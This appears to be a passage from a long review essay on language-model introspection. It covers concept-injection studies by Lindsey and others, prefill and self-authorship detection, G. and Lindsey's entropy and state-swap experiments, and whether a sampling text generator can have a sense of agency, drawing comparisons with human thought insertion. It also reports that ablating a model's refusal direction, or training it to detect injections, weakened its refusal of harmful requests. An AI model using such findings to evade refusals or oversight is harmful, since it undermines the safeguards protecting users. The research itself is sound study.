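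Models' answers about whether they wrote a passage fit best with inference from whatever evidence is available, as in Johnson and colleagues' account of how people judge the source of a memory. Models use style, plausibility, success and stray formatting, and they answer "not me" more often once somebody mentions that another author is possible. This resembles Wegner's condition of exclusivity, under which a rival cause weakens the sense of having done something. Researchers sometimes also tell the model what evidence to use. For example, G. and Lindsey told a Llama model that there was a 50% chance that researchers had written its opening, and asked it to consider whether the first sentence used phrasing it would naturally choose and whether the style changed abruptly.

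All of this evidence comes from models' answers, so it can't rule out that some models also use information that a reader of the transcript would not have. G. and Lindsey found that chat models predict the next word more confidently in their own text. A model that correctly denies writing a passage might be using that difference or only the prose, and researchers can't tell which without changing something inside the model while keeping the words the same.

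## Do language models notice injected states?

Concept injection lets researchers change a model's internal states without changing the text it reads. When the model starts its reply, nothing in the transcript shows whether a concept was injected, so the model can detect the injection better than chance only by using information from its internal states.

### Injecting a concept and asking about it

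Jack Lindsey of Anthropic ran the first experiment of this kind in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*. To find a pattern for "bread", he prompted the model with "Tell me about bread" and recorded its activations at one layer just before the reply. He then subtracted its average activations for the same request about 100 other words. If a model used three numbers for each token instead of thousands, the activations might be (2, 5, 1) for "bread" and (2, 1, 1) on average, so the pattern would be (0, 4, 0). Injecting it at strength 2 means adding (0, 8, 0) at the same layer while the model processes something else. Later layers then compute from the altered numbers.

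Lindsey made patterns for 50 words in this way. He then told each model that he could inject "thoughts" into its mind and would do so on half the trials. After a placeholder reply of "Ok", he asked, "Do you detect an injected thought? If so, what is the injected thought about?" The injection started just before this question and continued through the model's answer.

Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 did best, succeeding on about 20% of trials at the most effective layer and strength. To succeed, a model had to report an injected thought and name the right concept or something close to it. The publicly released Claude models claimed to detect a thought in none of 100 trials without an injection. Their reports were therefore much more reliable than their denials. If a model reported 20 of 100 injected thoughts, but denied detecting one in the other 80 trials and in 100 trials without an injection, all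 its reports would be correct, but 80 of its 180 denials (44%) would be wrong.

It also matters whether the model reports an injected thought before or after it mentions the concept. Injecting "bread" makes a model more likely to write about bread, so it could infer from its own words that someone had interfered, as anyone reading the transcript could. Lindsey therefore didn't count replies in which the model mentioned the concept before claiming to detect it. When he injected a pattern for text in capital letters, Opus 4.1 reported an injected thought and connected it with loudness or shouting before it had written anything that could have revealed the concept.

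The injection may also have made the model more likely to mention bread, and claiming to detect a thought was the easiest way to do so. Lindsey tested this by adding an instruction to talk about any concept if the model detected nothing. Opus 4.1 still reported the injection in 18% of 50 trials. It did much worse when nobody had explained the experiment. When asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, it said yes in 42% of trials with an injection and 20% without one, but only 2 of the 50 replies suggested it had recognised an injected concept.

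### Thoughts and text on the page

An injection might work by making the model process the input as if it contained extra words. To test this, Lindsey showed models a sentence such as "The old clock on the wall ticked loudly" and injected an unrelated concept over its tokens. He then asked them either to name the word they thought about while reading the line or to repeat the line. All the models performed well above chance on both tasks, and Opus 4 and 4.1 again did best. The models could therefore access the injected concept without it replacing the sentence.

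This is weaker evidence of self-knowledge than the detection result. Lindsey did not find it very surprising, because earlier research had shown that later layers represent more abstract information than the words themselves. The prompt also asked for a word the model was thinking about, so a model could answer "bread" simply because the injection made "bread" likely, without recognising that the concept came from anywhere other than the sentence.

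### Four criteria

Lindsey proposed four criteria for what he calls introspective awareness.

| Criterion | What it requires | Did the detection experiment meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The model describes its internal state correctly | Sometimes, in about one trial in five for the best models |
| Grounding | The description depends on that state and would change if the state changed | Yes, because the injection changed the answer |
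| Internality | The influence does not pass through the model's own output | Yes, when the report came before the concept appeared |
| Metacognitive representation | The model represents the fact that it is in the state, and does not just put the state into words | Only indirect evidence |

The last criterion excludes a model that answers "I am thinking about love" because someone has made "love" the most likely next word. Lindsey designed his question so that such an answer would not be enough. A pattern for "bread" should not in itself make "yes" more likely, so he reasoned that the model must have registered something about its state to say yes. He acknowledged that he had not shown this directly.

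*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) explains why accuracy alone can't show that a model meets the fourth criterion. A simple program could print "my activations were altered" whenever the activations exceeded a certain size. Its output might be very accurate and would depend on the internal state, but the program would not represent that state as its own.

### A general push towards "yes"

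An even simpler explanation is that injections make models say yes to anything. Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2026) found in *Detecting the Disturbance* that this fully explained the answers of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta. After an adjustment for its usual preference for "no", the model seemed to detect strong injections in the earliest layer with 97% accuracy. But the same injections increased its tendency to say yes just as much when it was asked whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment. Across 40 combinations of layer and strength, the shifts toward "yes" on the two questions had a correlation of 0.999.

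Lindsey had run a similar check with 20 questions whose correct answer was no, and found no increase in yes answers. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) used harder controls on two much larger open models, Alibaba's Qwen3-235B and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. With 821 concepts, Qwen reported an injection in up to 54% of coherent replies and Llama in up to 32%, depending on the layer. Neither model falsely reported an injection in a few dozen control trials.

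At many layers, however, the injected models answered yes just as often when asked whether another model had received an injection. Even at a setting where Qwen's answers to the two questions differed, it answered yes in 29% of trials when asked whether it felt as though it had hands, and in 16% when asked whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It reported its own injections more often than either, so a general shift towards yes does not fully explain the results. But only the difference between these rates is evidence of detection, and that difference is smaller than the headline figures suggest.

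Hahami and colleagues ran two further tests without yes-or-no questions, so a general tendency to say yes would not help. The small Llama model could pick out which of ten sentences had received an injection with up to 88% accuracy (chance was 10%), and which of two sentences had received the stronger injection with up to 83% accuracy (chance was 50%). However, it succeeded only when the injection was in the first few layers, and from layer 15 onwards it could not compare strengths at all. Changing activations so early is similar to changing the words themselves, and a model might spot the altered sentence much as it would spot one containing a strange word.

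### Detecting something without knowing what

When Qwen detected an injection but named the wrong concept, it guessed "apple" 75% of the time. Llama also guessed "apple" more than any other wrong word. Lederman and Mahowald found that the wrong guesses tended to be common, concrete and pleasant, whatever the injected concept. They concluded that the models detected something unusual but had no reliable access to what it was. On their account, a model names the concept correctly because the injection keeps pushing it towards that concept as it writes.

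Three other results support this. First, replacing the placeholder "Ok" with the concept itself, such as "Bread", improved naming by up to 18 percentage points and detection by up to 11. Neither model reported an injection with the prefill alone, so they were not treating a strange word in their own turn as proof of tampering. Second, Qwen detected injections about as often when the researchers stopped injecting at the end of the question, but it mentioned the right concept much less often if the injection had been in the later layers. Third, Qwen's wrong guesses appeared about 12 words into its replies, while the right ones appeared 15 to 43 words in on average, depending on the layer. It had often already answered yes or no with its first token.

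Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, found better identification in a smaller Qwen model with 32 billion parameters. They injected a concept during the first exchange of a conversation and stopped before asking about it, so the model had to rely on stored activations. They gave it a shuffled list of nine concepts and asked for the number of the right one. In answers read from one of its late layers, the model chose correctly almost every time for "programming" and 89% of the time for "death", but never for "cats" or "bread". Its choices carried 1.66 of a possible 3.17 bits of information, roughly as much as narrowing nine options down to three.

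The answer was a number in a shuffled list, so the injection could not have produced it simply by making the word "death" more likely. Lederman and Mahowald reply that the result shows only that an injection has lasting effects, not that the model recognises them as effects of an injection. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues accept this limit. In their data, the model identified concepts best with a prompt under which it detected injections no better than chance.

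### Signals that the answers deny

When asked plainly, the same Qwen model almost always denied an injection. The probability of "yes" was 0.2% without an injection and 0.3% with one. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues then applied the network's final step, which turns activations into word probabilities, to its intermediate layers. This method, the *logit lens*, shows roughly what the model would say if it stopped processing early. The signal for "yes" emerged well after the injected layers and could approach 100% near layer 60 of 64, but it dropped sharply in the last two or three layers.

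The choice of prompt can make a model look much better or worse at detecting injections. When the prompt included Lindsey's abstract and an explanation of how a model might access its earlier activations, the probability of "yes" rose to 39.9% with an injection but only 0.8% without one. The effect did not depend on the model learning something true, however. Accuracy was highest, at 84%, when the researchers asked vaguely whether any concept seemed salient and padded the prompt with meaningless filler. In a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, the explanation reduced accuracy from 75% to 38%.

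Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, traced how an injection can change the default answer of "No" in Google's Gemma 3 27B. They used a tool that separates a model's activity into components called features. Some features, which they call gates, promote the answer "No" when nothing unusual is happening. An injection activates a very large number of other features, each of which slightly suppresses the gates. When the researchers restored the gates to their normal activity during an injection, detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%.

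Restoring the gates had less effect on the model's ability to name the concept. With a prefill stating that it had detected a thought, the model named the correct concept in 46% of trials, down from 58%. Detection and naming therefore rely on largely different parts of the network, which fits Lederman and Mahowald's results.

### Where the ability comes from

Before chat training, Gemma claimed to detect an injection in about 40% of trials, whether or not there was one. The ability to tell these trials apart seems to come from *direct preference optimization*, a training stage in which a model learns from pairs of answers to favour the better one. Macar and colleagues tested OLMo, an open model whose developers published versions from each stage of training. The ability appeared after preference optimization, while learning to imitate example answers did not help. No particular subject in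 the training data was necessary.

Developers did not intend preference training to teach models to detect injections, and nobody has yet explained why it would. Chat training also seems to suppress the ability. When Macar and colleagues removed the direction in Gemma's activations that makes it refuse requests, detection rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, and false reports rose from none to 7.3%. They suspect that models learn to deny having thoughts while learning to refuse. They also trained a single fixed pattern that, when added to the model's activations, raised detection by 75 percentage points on concepts that were not in the training data, without causing any false reports.

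Macar and colleagues also describe work by Joshua Fonseca Rivera and David Africa, who trained models to detect and identify injected concepts. Their best results were 95.5% detection and 71.2% correct identification on new concepts, with no false reports, although the training weakened the models' tendency to refuse harmful requests. These results show that models can learn to detect injections reliably, but they are weaker evidence about untrained models, because the training may have created a new mechanism instead of strengthening an existing one.

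### Unusual, or injected?

Lindsey's design had only two kinds of trial, so "someone injected a thought" and "something is unusual" were always true or false together. Singh and colleagues separated the two claims by adding trials in which they left the activations alone but wrote in the prompt that the model was obsessed with a certain concept. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B, which had seemed able to detect injections, often classified these trials as injections too.

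That mistake is partly excusable, because the only other answer available was that nothing had happened, and a prompt like that does affect a model's activations. But the models still failed when they could also answer that someone had manipulated the text. Llama was close to chance and favoured "injection", while Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened. In Pearson-Vogel and colleagues' study, falsely telling the model that the researchers had retrained it worked about as well as telling it about the injection. These results suggest that the models respond to something unusual and take the explanation from the prompt.

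Singh and colleagues could not test Opus 4.1 because outsiders have no access to its activations. They also do not claim that models lack introspection. A system could monitor its own state well and still not know whether a change in it came from the text or from a researcher.

### Detection and thought insertion

A model that reports an injected thought is right that someone put it there, whereas Frith's patient was wrong to think Chris had. The equivalent mistake for a model would be to report an injected thought when there was none, which the Claude models did not do in Lindsey's control trials. Their usual mistake was to treat an altered state as normal. Wegner and Wheatley's students made a similar mistake when they rated stops forced by the accomplice as partly their own intention.

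Singh and colleagues' trials come closer to the patient's mistake, since the models attributed the effect of ordinary text to interference with their activations. But the researchers had told the models that someone might interfere, much as Olson and colleagues told volunteers that a scanner could influence their thoughts. Nobody had suggested to Frith's patient that the thoughts came from Chris. When Lindsey didn't tell Opus 4.1 that concepts might be injected, it hardly ever mentioned an injected concept.

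Patients and models also lack different information. The woman with thoughts about death knew their content but not whose they were. In Lederman and Mahowald's experiments, the prompt identified who was responsible, but the models often could not identify the thought. Detecting an anomaly without identifying its content is therefore not a good match for thought insertion.

Noticing an injected state is closer to the first step in some explanations of thought insertion. Parrott, and Sterzer and his colleagues, argue that the patient first finds a thought odd and then looks for an explanation, which the oddness alone does not provide. The models' reports also involve noticing something odd and then interpreting it, but the models have to guess what the thought is, while patients have to explain where it came from.

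Ratcliffe and Wilkinson's traveller also senses that something is wrong before she realises she has forgotten her passport. But she realises this through a thought that was already forming, while Qwen's correct answers seem to depend on the injection continuing to push it towards the word.

Lederman and Mahowald make their own comparison with healthy people. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that people often can't observe the causes of their behaviour and give plausible guesses instead. The man who said he liked earrings was guessing in this way, and "apple" is a similar but less plausible guess.

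## Do language models check words against an earlier intention?

A language model that has to say whether it meant a word in its own turn can use the text so far to work out afresh what it would have said, or it can consult a stored trace of what it was about to say. Similarly, a woman who can't tell whether she or her husband put "capers" on the family shopping list can look in the cupboard and ask herself whether she would have wanted them, or she can try to remember deciding to buy them.

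Language models keep traces of what they were likely to say. As a model processes each token, the software stores the resulting activations, and the model reads from them when it processes later tokens, through a mechanism called *attention*. By the end of a user's question, the activations already contain information about how the reply is likely to begin. This information remains even if a developer then supplies the first word.

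The earlier tokens fully determine the trace, so the model could in principle compute all of it again. The woman, however, might remember a recipe she saw on television, which she couldn't work out from what is in her cupboard. For a model, the two methods should usually give the same answer, so researchers can't tell from its answers alone which one it used. The first method is at least feasible. Singh and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which Binder and colleagues trained models to predict their own behaviour. The models did this better than other models with the same information, perhaps by running through what they would do. To find out whether a model consults its trace, researchers have to change the trace and leave the words alone.

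### The "bread" experiment

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey asked Claude models what word came to mind when they read a sentence such as "Fog shrouded the valley below the mountain". He then filled in an unrelated word, such as "bread", as the model's reply and asked, "Did you mean to say that, or was it an accident?" The models usually answered that it was an accident.

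Lindsey then ran the conversation again and injected the pattern for "bread" over the tokens of the sentence, so that it was present before the word appeared. Claude Opus 4.1 now tended to say that it had meant the word. He tested 50 random pairs of sentences and words, and the model disowned the word significantly less often when the injection fell within a certain range of layers. He also ran trials with no injection and trials with the pattern for a different word, to check whether any disturbance would have the same effect.

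When Lindsey instead injected the matching pattern after the word, over the question about whether it was an accident, the model did not become similarly willing to claim the word. If the injection had worked just by making bread a likely topic, it should have worked there too. The model was apparently comparing the word with its activations from before the word.

Once it had accepted a word, the model made up a reason for it. In one of Lindsey's two examples, the reason was plausible and the model stood by it. In the "bread" example, the model linked the word to the sentence in such a strange way that it then backed away from the explanation. Lindsey did not count this kind of backing away as a disavowal, so some of the answers he counted as acceptances were hesitant. The invented reasons resemble those of the man who liked earrings, though he was defending a choice and the model was defending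 a single word.

The injection worked best slightly more than halfway through the network. Injecting about two thirds of the way through, which had worked best when Lindsey asked Opus 4.1 to detect injected thoughts, had no effect here. Checking a word and noticing an injected concept therefore seem to rely on different processes, and a model could be good at only one of them.

Opus 4 and 4.1 showed the largest drop in disavowals, and many other Claude models showed smaller drops. These are less convincing because Lindsey reported each model's best result across the layers and injection strengths he tried. With 50 trials per setting, chance can shift a rate by several percentage points, and picking the best setting favours chance shifts in the expected direction.

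### An intention or an expectation

Lindsey suggests a possible mechanism for the comparison. In attention, the current token produces a *query*, each earlier token has a *key*, and the model takes most information from the tokens whose keys best match the query. If the query represents the word in the reply and the key represents the word the model was about to produce, the strength of the match indicates whether the two agree. Lindsey has not traced this mechanism in a Claude model.

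The meaning of the injected pattern is also unclear. Lindsey recorded it just before the model would have replied to "Tell me about bread", so it may represent a plan to talk about bread. Derek Shiller, in *Skepticism about introspection in LLMs*, suggests that it might indicate only that bread would fit naturally into what comes next. People online often follow a stray string of letters with an explanation, such as a cat walking over the keyboard. A model that predicts such text has to detect when something doesn't fit, and looking up expectations it has already computed takes less computation.

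Shiller therefore accepts that the model consults its earlier states, but he calls this efficient reuse rather than introspection. He thinks an injection might also stop a base model from blaming the cat for gibberish in a Reddit comment. Researchers could test this by running the "bread" experiment on a comment by an invented Reddit user. If the injection worked as well there, the model would be checking whether a word suits the text, regardless of who supposedly wrote it.

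The trace may also not be about the reply. Activations halfway through the network also represent what the sentence is about, so the injection may have led the model to treat the sentence as partly about bread. The model may then have worked out afresh that "bread" was a sensible answer. Lindsey checked that the model could still repeat the sentence, but a person can repeat a sentence correctly and still misunderstand it. He acknowledges a range of possibilities between rereading the raw words and consulting a finished intention. The experiment rules out only the possibility that the model just rereads the raw words.

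### More certain after its own words

In May 2026, G. and Lindsey published a study of a check that language models seem to run without being asked. A base model learns only to predict text from other sources, so it gains nothing from knowing which text is its own. A chat model reads its own replies as it writes them, so recognising them could be useful.

G. and Lindsey compared how uncertain models were about the next token when reading different kinds of reply to 20 ordinary questions, such as how to make a good cup of coffee. Across several families and sizes of model, the entropy of chat models' predictions was three to four times lower on their own text than on text from other sources. If a model's entropy were 2 bits on someone else's reply, equivalent to choosing between four equally likely tokens, it would be 0.5 to 0.67 bits on its own reply, equivalent to choosing between about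 one and a half.

The difference appeared mainly in the assistant's turn and was greatest when the model used its default character rather than one a developer had assigned. Training on example answers, or on pairs of better and worse answers, was enough to produce some of it. This surprised G. and Lindsey, because neither method has the model learn from replies it has just written. They suggest that chat training first makes a model more confident in the assistant's turn, that the model then writes more predictable text, and that reading this text makes it more confident still.

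### Working the equation

G. and Lindsey attribute part of the difference to surprise. They found patterns in the activations that track how surprising the latest token was. Pushing the activations towards high surprise made the model's next prediction less certain, and pushing them towards low surprise made it more certain. The model also had patterns that tracked its own uncertainty, but pushing the activations along these had almost no effect.

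To measure the effect of a single token, they kept the preceding text fixed, added one token chosen from anywhere between the most and least probable, and recorded how the entropy changed. The results roughly followed a straight line:

(*H′* − *H*)/*H* ≈ *a* × (*S* − *H*)/*H* + *b*.

Here *H* is the entropy of the prediction before the token, *H′* is the entropy of the next prediction, and *S* is the surprise of the token that was added. The left side is the relative change in uncertainty. The fraction on the right is the token's excess surprise, which is zero when the token is as surprising as the model expected on average. *a* measures how strongly the model responds to excess surprise, and *b* is the relative change when excess surprise is zero.

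Suppose that *H* is 0.5 nats (a nat is the unit for natural logarithms, about 1.44 bits). A token with a probability of 0.9 has a surprise of −ln 0.9, or 0.11 nats, so its excess surprise is (0.11 − 0.5)/0.5 = −0.79. A token with a probability of 0.01 has a surprise of 4.61 nats and an excess surprise of 8.21. If *a* were 0.1, and *b* were 0 for ordinary web text and −0.2 for a chat reply, the entropy would change as follows:

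| Probability of the added token | Excess surprise | New entropy, web text | New entropy, chat reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | −0.79 | 0.46 nats | 0.36 nats |
| 0.01 | 8.21 | 0.91 nats | 0.81 nats |

The values of *a* and *b* are invented, but they follow the pattern G. and Lindsey found. They found that *a* was similar for a chat model starting a reply, the same model reading web text and a base model reading web text, while *b* was close to zero for web text and strongly negative for the chat reply. An improbable token therefore makes any of these models much less certain, but a chat model starting a reply becomes more certain even after a token of ordinary surprise.

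That extra gain in certainty can't continue throughout a reply. If each token cut the entropy by a fifth, ten tokens would bring it from 0.5 nats to about 0.05. The chat measurements come from the first token of a reply, and the equation may describe later tokens less well.

The equation also explains why other people's text raises a model's uncertainty. A model's own tokens have no excess surprise on average, but another author's usually do, and each improbable word raises the entropy.

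But this signal responds to improbable words whether or not the model chose them. If a model samples a word that had a 1% chance, its uncertainty rises as much as if a developer had typed the word. G. and Lindsey also had a base model continue web text at different temperatures. As the text grew, the model's entropy stayed about level at the ordinary setting but fell at lower temperatures, where the software picks probable words more often. The same model wrote all these texts, so the falling entropy reflected how predictable they were.

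### Committing to a topic

A surprise signal compares each token with the prediction made just before it. An intention would have to cover more than the next word, so G. and Lindsey also looked for a plan for the whole reply. They wrote eight pairs of prompts, each with one open prompt, such as "Think of a food and explain why you find it interesting", and one that named a topic, such as haggis.

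When they sampled 50 replies to each open prompt, the chat model's replies covered a narrower range of topics than the base model's in all eight cases. They interpret this as evidence that the chat model commits to a topic before its first word. The narrow range alone doesn't show that, because a model could favor the same few topics every time and still settle on one only as it generates the reply.

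Their next test gives better evidence. They took the first few words of the chat model's own answer to a specific prompt, such as "Haggis is", and placed them after either the specific prompt or the open one. In all eight cases, the model was less certain over the rest of its reply when the words followed the open prompt. An unfamiliar style can't explain the difference, because the words were identical and the model had written them itself. The difference also wasn't just because an open question leaves more room for uncertainty, since the base model showed the opposite pattern, perhaps because the supplied topic narrowed down what it might say. The chat model behaved as if it had been going to talk about something else and "haggis" had interrupted it.

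Earlier work at Anthropic similarly found that when Claude wrote rhyming verse, it chose the word at the end of a line before writing the words leading up to it.

### Swapping the stored question

G. and Lindsey then tested whether a model uses such a plan when someone asks it about prefills. They gave Llama-3.1-70B the prompt that warned of a 50% chance of a prefill. The model had to answer the question and then say whether its answer had been prefilled.

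In one version of the test, Llama answered an open prompt freely and, without any interference, correctly reported no prefill. The researchers then replaced the stored states for the user's turn with those from the matching specific prompt. For example, if Llama had written about sushi, its answer stayed the same, but the stored states for the question now came from a request to describe haggis. Llama then reported that somebody had prefilled its answer, although it had written every word. In all eight domains, the swap caused this mistake for at least one of the moments at which the researchers tried it. It did so in only five when they made it at the first token of the answer, so the result of eight out of eight depends partly on trying several moments.

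The reverse swap stopped Llama from detecting real prefills. The researchers tested it in the five domains where a short prefill reliably made the model report one. They replaced the states for the open prompt with those for the prompt that matched the prefill, so that the stored question agreed with the supplied words. The probability of the verdict "prefilled", which had ranged from 0.56 to 0.99, fell below 0.01 in four domains and to 0.16 in the fifth, chemical elements.

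The swap changed the verdict even when it was made after Llama had finished its answer and was about to analyse it. Llama therefore seems to compare the answer with the stored states only when it needs to give a verdict, not continuously while writing.

The researchers also tested whether this comparison uses the surprise signal. They split the effect of the swap into a part along the patterns for surprise and entropy, and the remainder. The first part alone did not change the verdict, while the remainder alone reproduced the whole effect. If these patterns capture everything the model represents about surprise, its verdicts on prefills do not depend on surprise.

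A model may therefore become less certain after a foreign word and still not report it, or report it for a different reason. This could explain some conflicting results about self-recognition. The preference for familiar text that Wataoka and Takahashi found varies with how surprising the text is to the model, but the authorship judgements that Ackerman and Panickssery studied hardly do. It may also partly explain why Wang and colleagues found almost no correlation between detecting a prefill and resisting it, though they measured resistance by the model's final position, not its entropy.

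The swap may change more than an intention. If the stored question is "Describe haggis", an answer about sushi is off the topic, and any reader would find it suspicious. Llama might be checking the answer against what it had planned to say, or it might be rereading the user's question and working out afresh what a good answer would be. G. and Lindsey favour the first explanation, but their result fits both. Asking the model to repeat the user's question after the swap would help distinguish them. If it still repeated the open question correctly and called its own answer prefilled, a stored plan would be the better explanation.

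The reasons Llama gave for its verdicts don't show whether it checked the words against an earlier intention. In one transcript, it was asked to think of a colour, and the researchers had prefilled the start of its answer with a sentence about a deep, rich blue. Llama correctly reported the prefill, explaining that the first sentence seemed "a bit more poetic" than its usual tone. But the prompt had told it to look for changes of style, so it may only have been echoing the prompt.

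### Beside the reaching hand

The comparator model of movement also compares a result with something that came before it. Its parts correspond to parts of a language model only roughly:

| | A woman reaching for a cup | A chat model writing a reply |
|---|---|---|
| Intention | To have her fingers around the handle | The topic or word that its stored states favour |
| Command | Signals to the muscles of her arm | Probabilities from which the software draws a token |
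| Prediction | What she will see and feel if the arm obeys | The same probabilities |
| Result | Sensations from her hand and eyes | The token that joins the text |
| Comparison | Predicted with actual sensations | Each token with its probability, and on request the reply with the stored states |

The biggest difference is that a model has no separate prediction. The same probabilities determine the next word and measure how surprising it is. Lukitsch's account of thinking is closer to this than the standard comparator is, because it also uses one representation for both the command and the prediction.

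A second difference is that a chat model computes probabilities for the next token even when a developer types it, whereas the woman's brain has made no prediction when a friend lifts her arm. The model can therefore recognise a prefill only by how poorly it matches those probabilities, not by the absence of a prediction.

It is also harder for a model than for a person to recognise its own errors. The darts player knows that a bad throw was hers because her brain predicted the result from the command it actually sent. A model's activations record how likely each word was, but software outside the network chooses the word. When it happens to choose a word with a 1% probability, that word looks the same to the model as one that somebody inserted. The model can only compare the word with its earlier probabilities, as if the darts player had to judge every throw by where she had aimed.

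However, the model gets the result back very reliably. The woman's sensations are late and noisy, but within a conversation the model receives every token exactly as the software chose it. *Why simulator AIs want to be active inference AIs*, an essay on GPT models, calls their feedback loop between action and perception "sort of broken", but it refers to the effects of a model's text on the world, which the model learns about only if someone trains it again on newer data.

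The comparison also serves a different purpose in a model than in the woman's brain, which uses its prediction to correct her hand before it misses the cup. A model can't change a token it has already produced, and a surprising token mainly makes its next predictions less certain. Llama compares its answer with the stored question even later, as someone might check a finished letter against her notes.

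Still, the swap produces the closest thing so far to thought insertion in a machine. Llama wrote an answer and then attributed it to someone else because the answer no longer matched the stored states that had led to it. This resembles Frith's original theory, in which a thought seems foreign when it occurs without registering as intended. The resemblance is limited because the researchers deliberately damaged the record and told Llama to expect another author. The "bread" experiment is closer to Lind's word exchanges, in which speakers accepted a replacement word as their own when it came at the right moment.

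### Older models, simple prompts and replication

G. and Lindsey ran some of their experiments only on Llama-3.1-70B, and all their models were well behind the best ones of 2026. Their prompts were short questions. An AI agent working on a long task reads its own words mixed with files, search results and other programs' output, and nobody knows whether the same signals are still present in that setting. Lindsey's earlier study used stronger models but tried only one or a few wordings for each experiment, and the patterns it injected are unlike any that occur in training.

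As of October 2026, there is no known replication of the "bread" experiment or the state swap. Outsiders can't repeat Lindsey's experiments on the original Claude models. The two studies also share an author, so they are not fully independent.

Other researchers have tried to replicate Lindsey's separate experiment on detecting injected thoughts, with mixed results. *Emergent introspection does not replicate on Llama 3.1 405B* reports no successes in 400 trials, but Lederman and Mahowald found some detection in the same model. *Introspection or entropy?* reproduced the effect in open models, though its author does not think it amounts to introspection. Because results can vary this much on a single model, one set of prompts is not enough to establish the "bread" result either.

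In the closest test on an open model, Pearson-Vogel and colleagues had Qwen identify a concept from stored activations. Qwen's success shows that an open model can use information from its earlier states, but not that it compares its own words with that information. The state swap would be easier to repeat than the "bread" experiment, because anyone with enough computing power can run Llama-3.1-70B and change its stored states.

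## Can a sampling text generator have a sense of agency?

Suppose someone asks a chat model to name a food and it answers "sushi". We can ask whether the model controlled the word, whether it represents itself as the word's source, and whether it felt anything in producing it. People seldom separate these questions, because a woman who says "sushi" to a waiter controls the word, takes it to be hers and feels herself saying it. But the answers can differ, as when the helpers in facilitated communication controlled the typing and attributed it to their clients. A ship's autopilot can turn the rudder and log itself as the cause, and few people think it feels anything.

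The helpers show that control is not enough for a sense of agency. A system would have a *functional* sense of agency if some internal state marked words as its own, depended on how the words were produced and affected what the system did next. Whether the system also feels that it is the author is a separate question, and no experiment on language models has measured such a feeling.

Philosophers do not even agree that artificial systems can act. Wong's *Interrogating artificial agency* describes a literature divided between sceptics and believers, with no systematic discussion of the question, and recommends examining both how a system is built and how it behaves. Sceptics about language models can point to random sampling, the many characters a model can play and the way models describe themselves.

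### A word drawn at random

A program outside the network draws each word, and the network has no information about the choice until it receives the word as input. A sceptic can therefore conclude that nothing in the network decided to say "sushi".

A woman who can't decide where to go on holiday rules out Paris because of the cost, then rolls a die with Rome, her favourite, on four faces and Lisbon and Athens on one each. If the die lands on Rome, going there is still her doing, because she chose the options and set the odds. The network does much the same when it assigns probabilities to possible next words.

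How much the random draw contributes to the choice of word depends on how the network spreads the probabilities. If the network gives one word a probability of 0.98, the program will pick that word about 98 times in 100. If it spreads the probability evenly over fifty words, the draw determines which one appears, though the network has still excluded the rest of the vocabulary. Picking one token from a vocabulary of 128,000 takes about 17 bits of information. With fifty equally likely words, the draw supplies log₂ 50, or 5.6 bits, and the network supplies the other 11 or so. With 0.98 on one word and the remaining 0.02 shared among the other 49, the draw supplies a quarter of a bit on average.

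A chat model writing its own reply is usually confident about the next token. G. and Lindsey measured a median entropy of 0.02 nats for Llama-3.1-70B on its own chat text, so for at least half of the tokens, the most likely choice had a probability of at least 0.98 (*e* to the power −0.02). Random sampling had little effect on those tokens. On web text the median was 1.74 nats, equivalent to a choice between about six equally likely tokens.

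Even a small chance of an unlikely draw at each step becomes large over a long reply. If the most likely token has a probability of 0.98 at every step of a 100-token reply, the program will pick it every time in only 13% of replies (0.98 to the power 100). The other 87% will contain at least one token with a probability of 0.02 or less. An unexpected synonym makes little difference, but an unexpected first word could change the subject of the whole reply.

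The comparison with the die is imperfect, because the woman decided to roll it and can ignore the result. A developer decides to sample a model's words, and the model can't take back an unwelcome one, only write a correction after it. These limits on the model's control have nothing to do with chance. A developer can remove the chance by setting the temperature to zero, so that the program always takes the most probable token, but it would be odd if that gave the model a sense of agency.

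Sampling is a bigger problem for self-attribution. Suppose that half the time a developer types the next word, picking evenly from the same fifty words, and that the model has a perfect record of its own predictions. The probability that a given word came from the model is then as follows:

| What the network predicted | Word that appears | Probability that it came from the model |
|---|---|---|
| 0.98 on one word | The favoured word | 98% |
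| 0.98 on one word | One of the other 49 | 2% |
| 0.02 on each of fifty words | Any of them | 50% |

When the fifty words are equally likely, the record is no help. When the network favours one word and another appears, the model should disown the word that appeared, but the model will be wrong whenever the program simply drew an unlikely word. The woman avoids both problems because she remembers rolling the die. Software could give a model something similar by logging each draw and passing the log to the network. The model therefore lacks information about the draw, and a less random draw would only partly make up for that.

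### A model that can play any speaker

In September 2022 a writer known as Janus published an essay called *Simulators*. As Astral Codex Ten explains, earlier writers on AI safety had debated whether to build agents, genies (which carry out commands) or oracles (which answer questions), and Janus argued that models like GPT are none of these. Janus compared such a model to the laws of physics, which have no plans themselves but govern both people, who do, and rocks, which don't. A model trained to predict text can likewise continue a pirate's speech or a weather report, and any intentions in the speech belong to the pirate rather than the model.

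G. and Lindsey credit Murray Shanahan and colleagues with developing, in 2023, the view that chat training selects one character, the assistant, from the many that a model can play, and that the model has no special identification with it. On this view, asking whether the model has a sense of agency would be asking about the wrong subject. The assistant might have one, but only in the way that a fictional character such as Hamlet does.

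G. and Lindsey found that the assistant is more than just one of the characters a model can play. They told five models to speak as a pirate and as a scientist, and each model was more certain when reading its own text than when reading another model's text in the same character. They also had Llama write as eight personas and read the results as each of them. Llama was more certain when the writing and reading personas matched, and most certain when both were the default assistant. The effect was much weaker in the base model. One likely reason is that chat training usually adjusts only the assistant's words.

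A defender of the simulator view can reply that the model has just had more practice at one role than at the others. This explains the results equally well, since practice should make a model more certain. But the defender then accepts that training produces a favoured speaker, and without something like that, the "I" in a model's "I wrote that" would not refer to anything stable.

### Descriptions that follow the question

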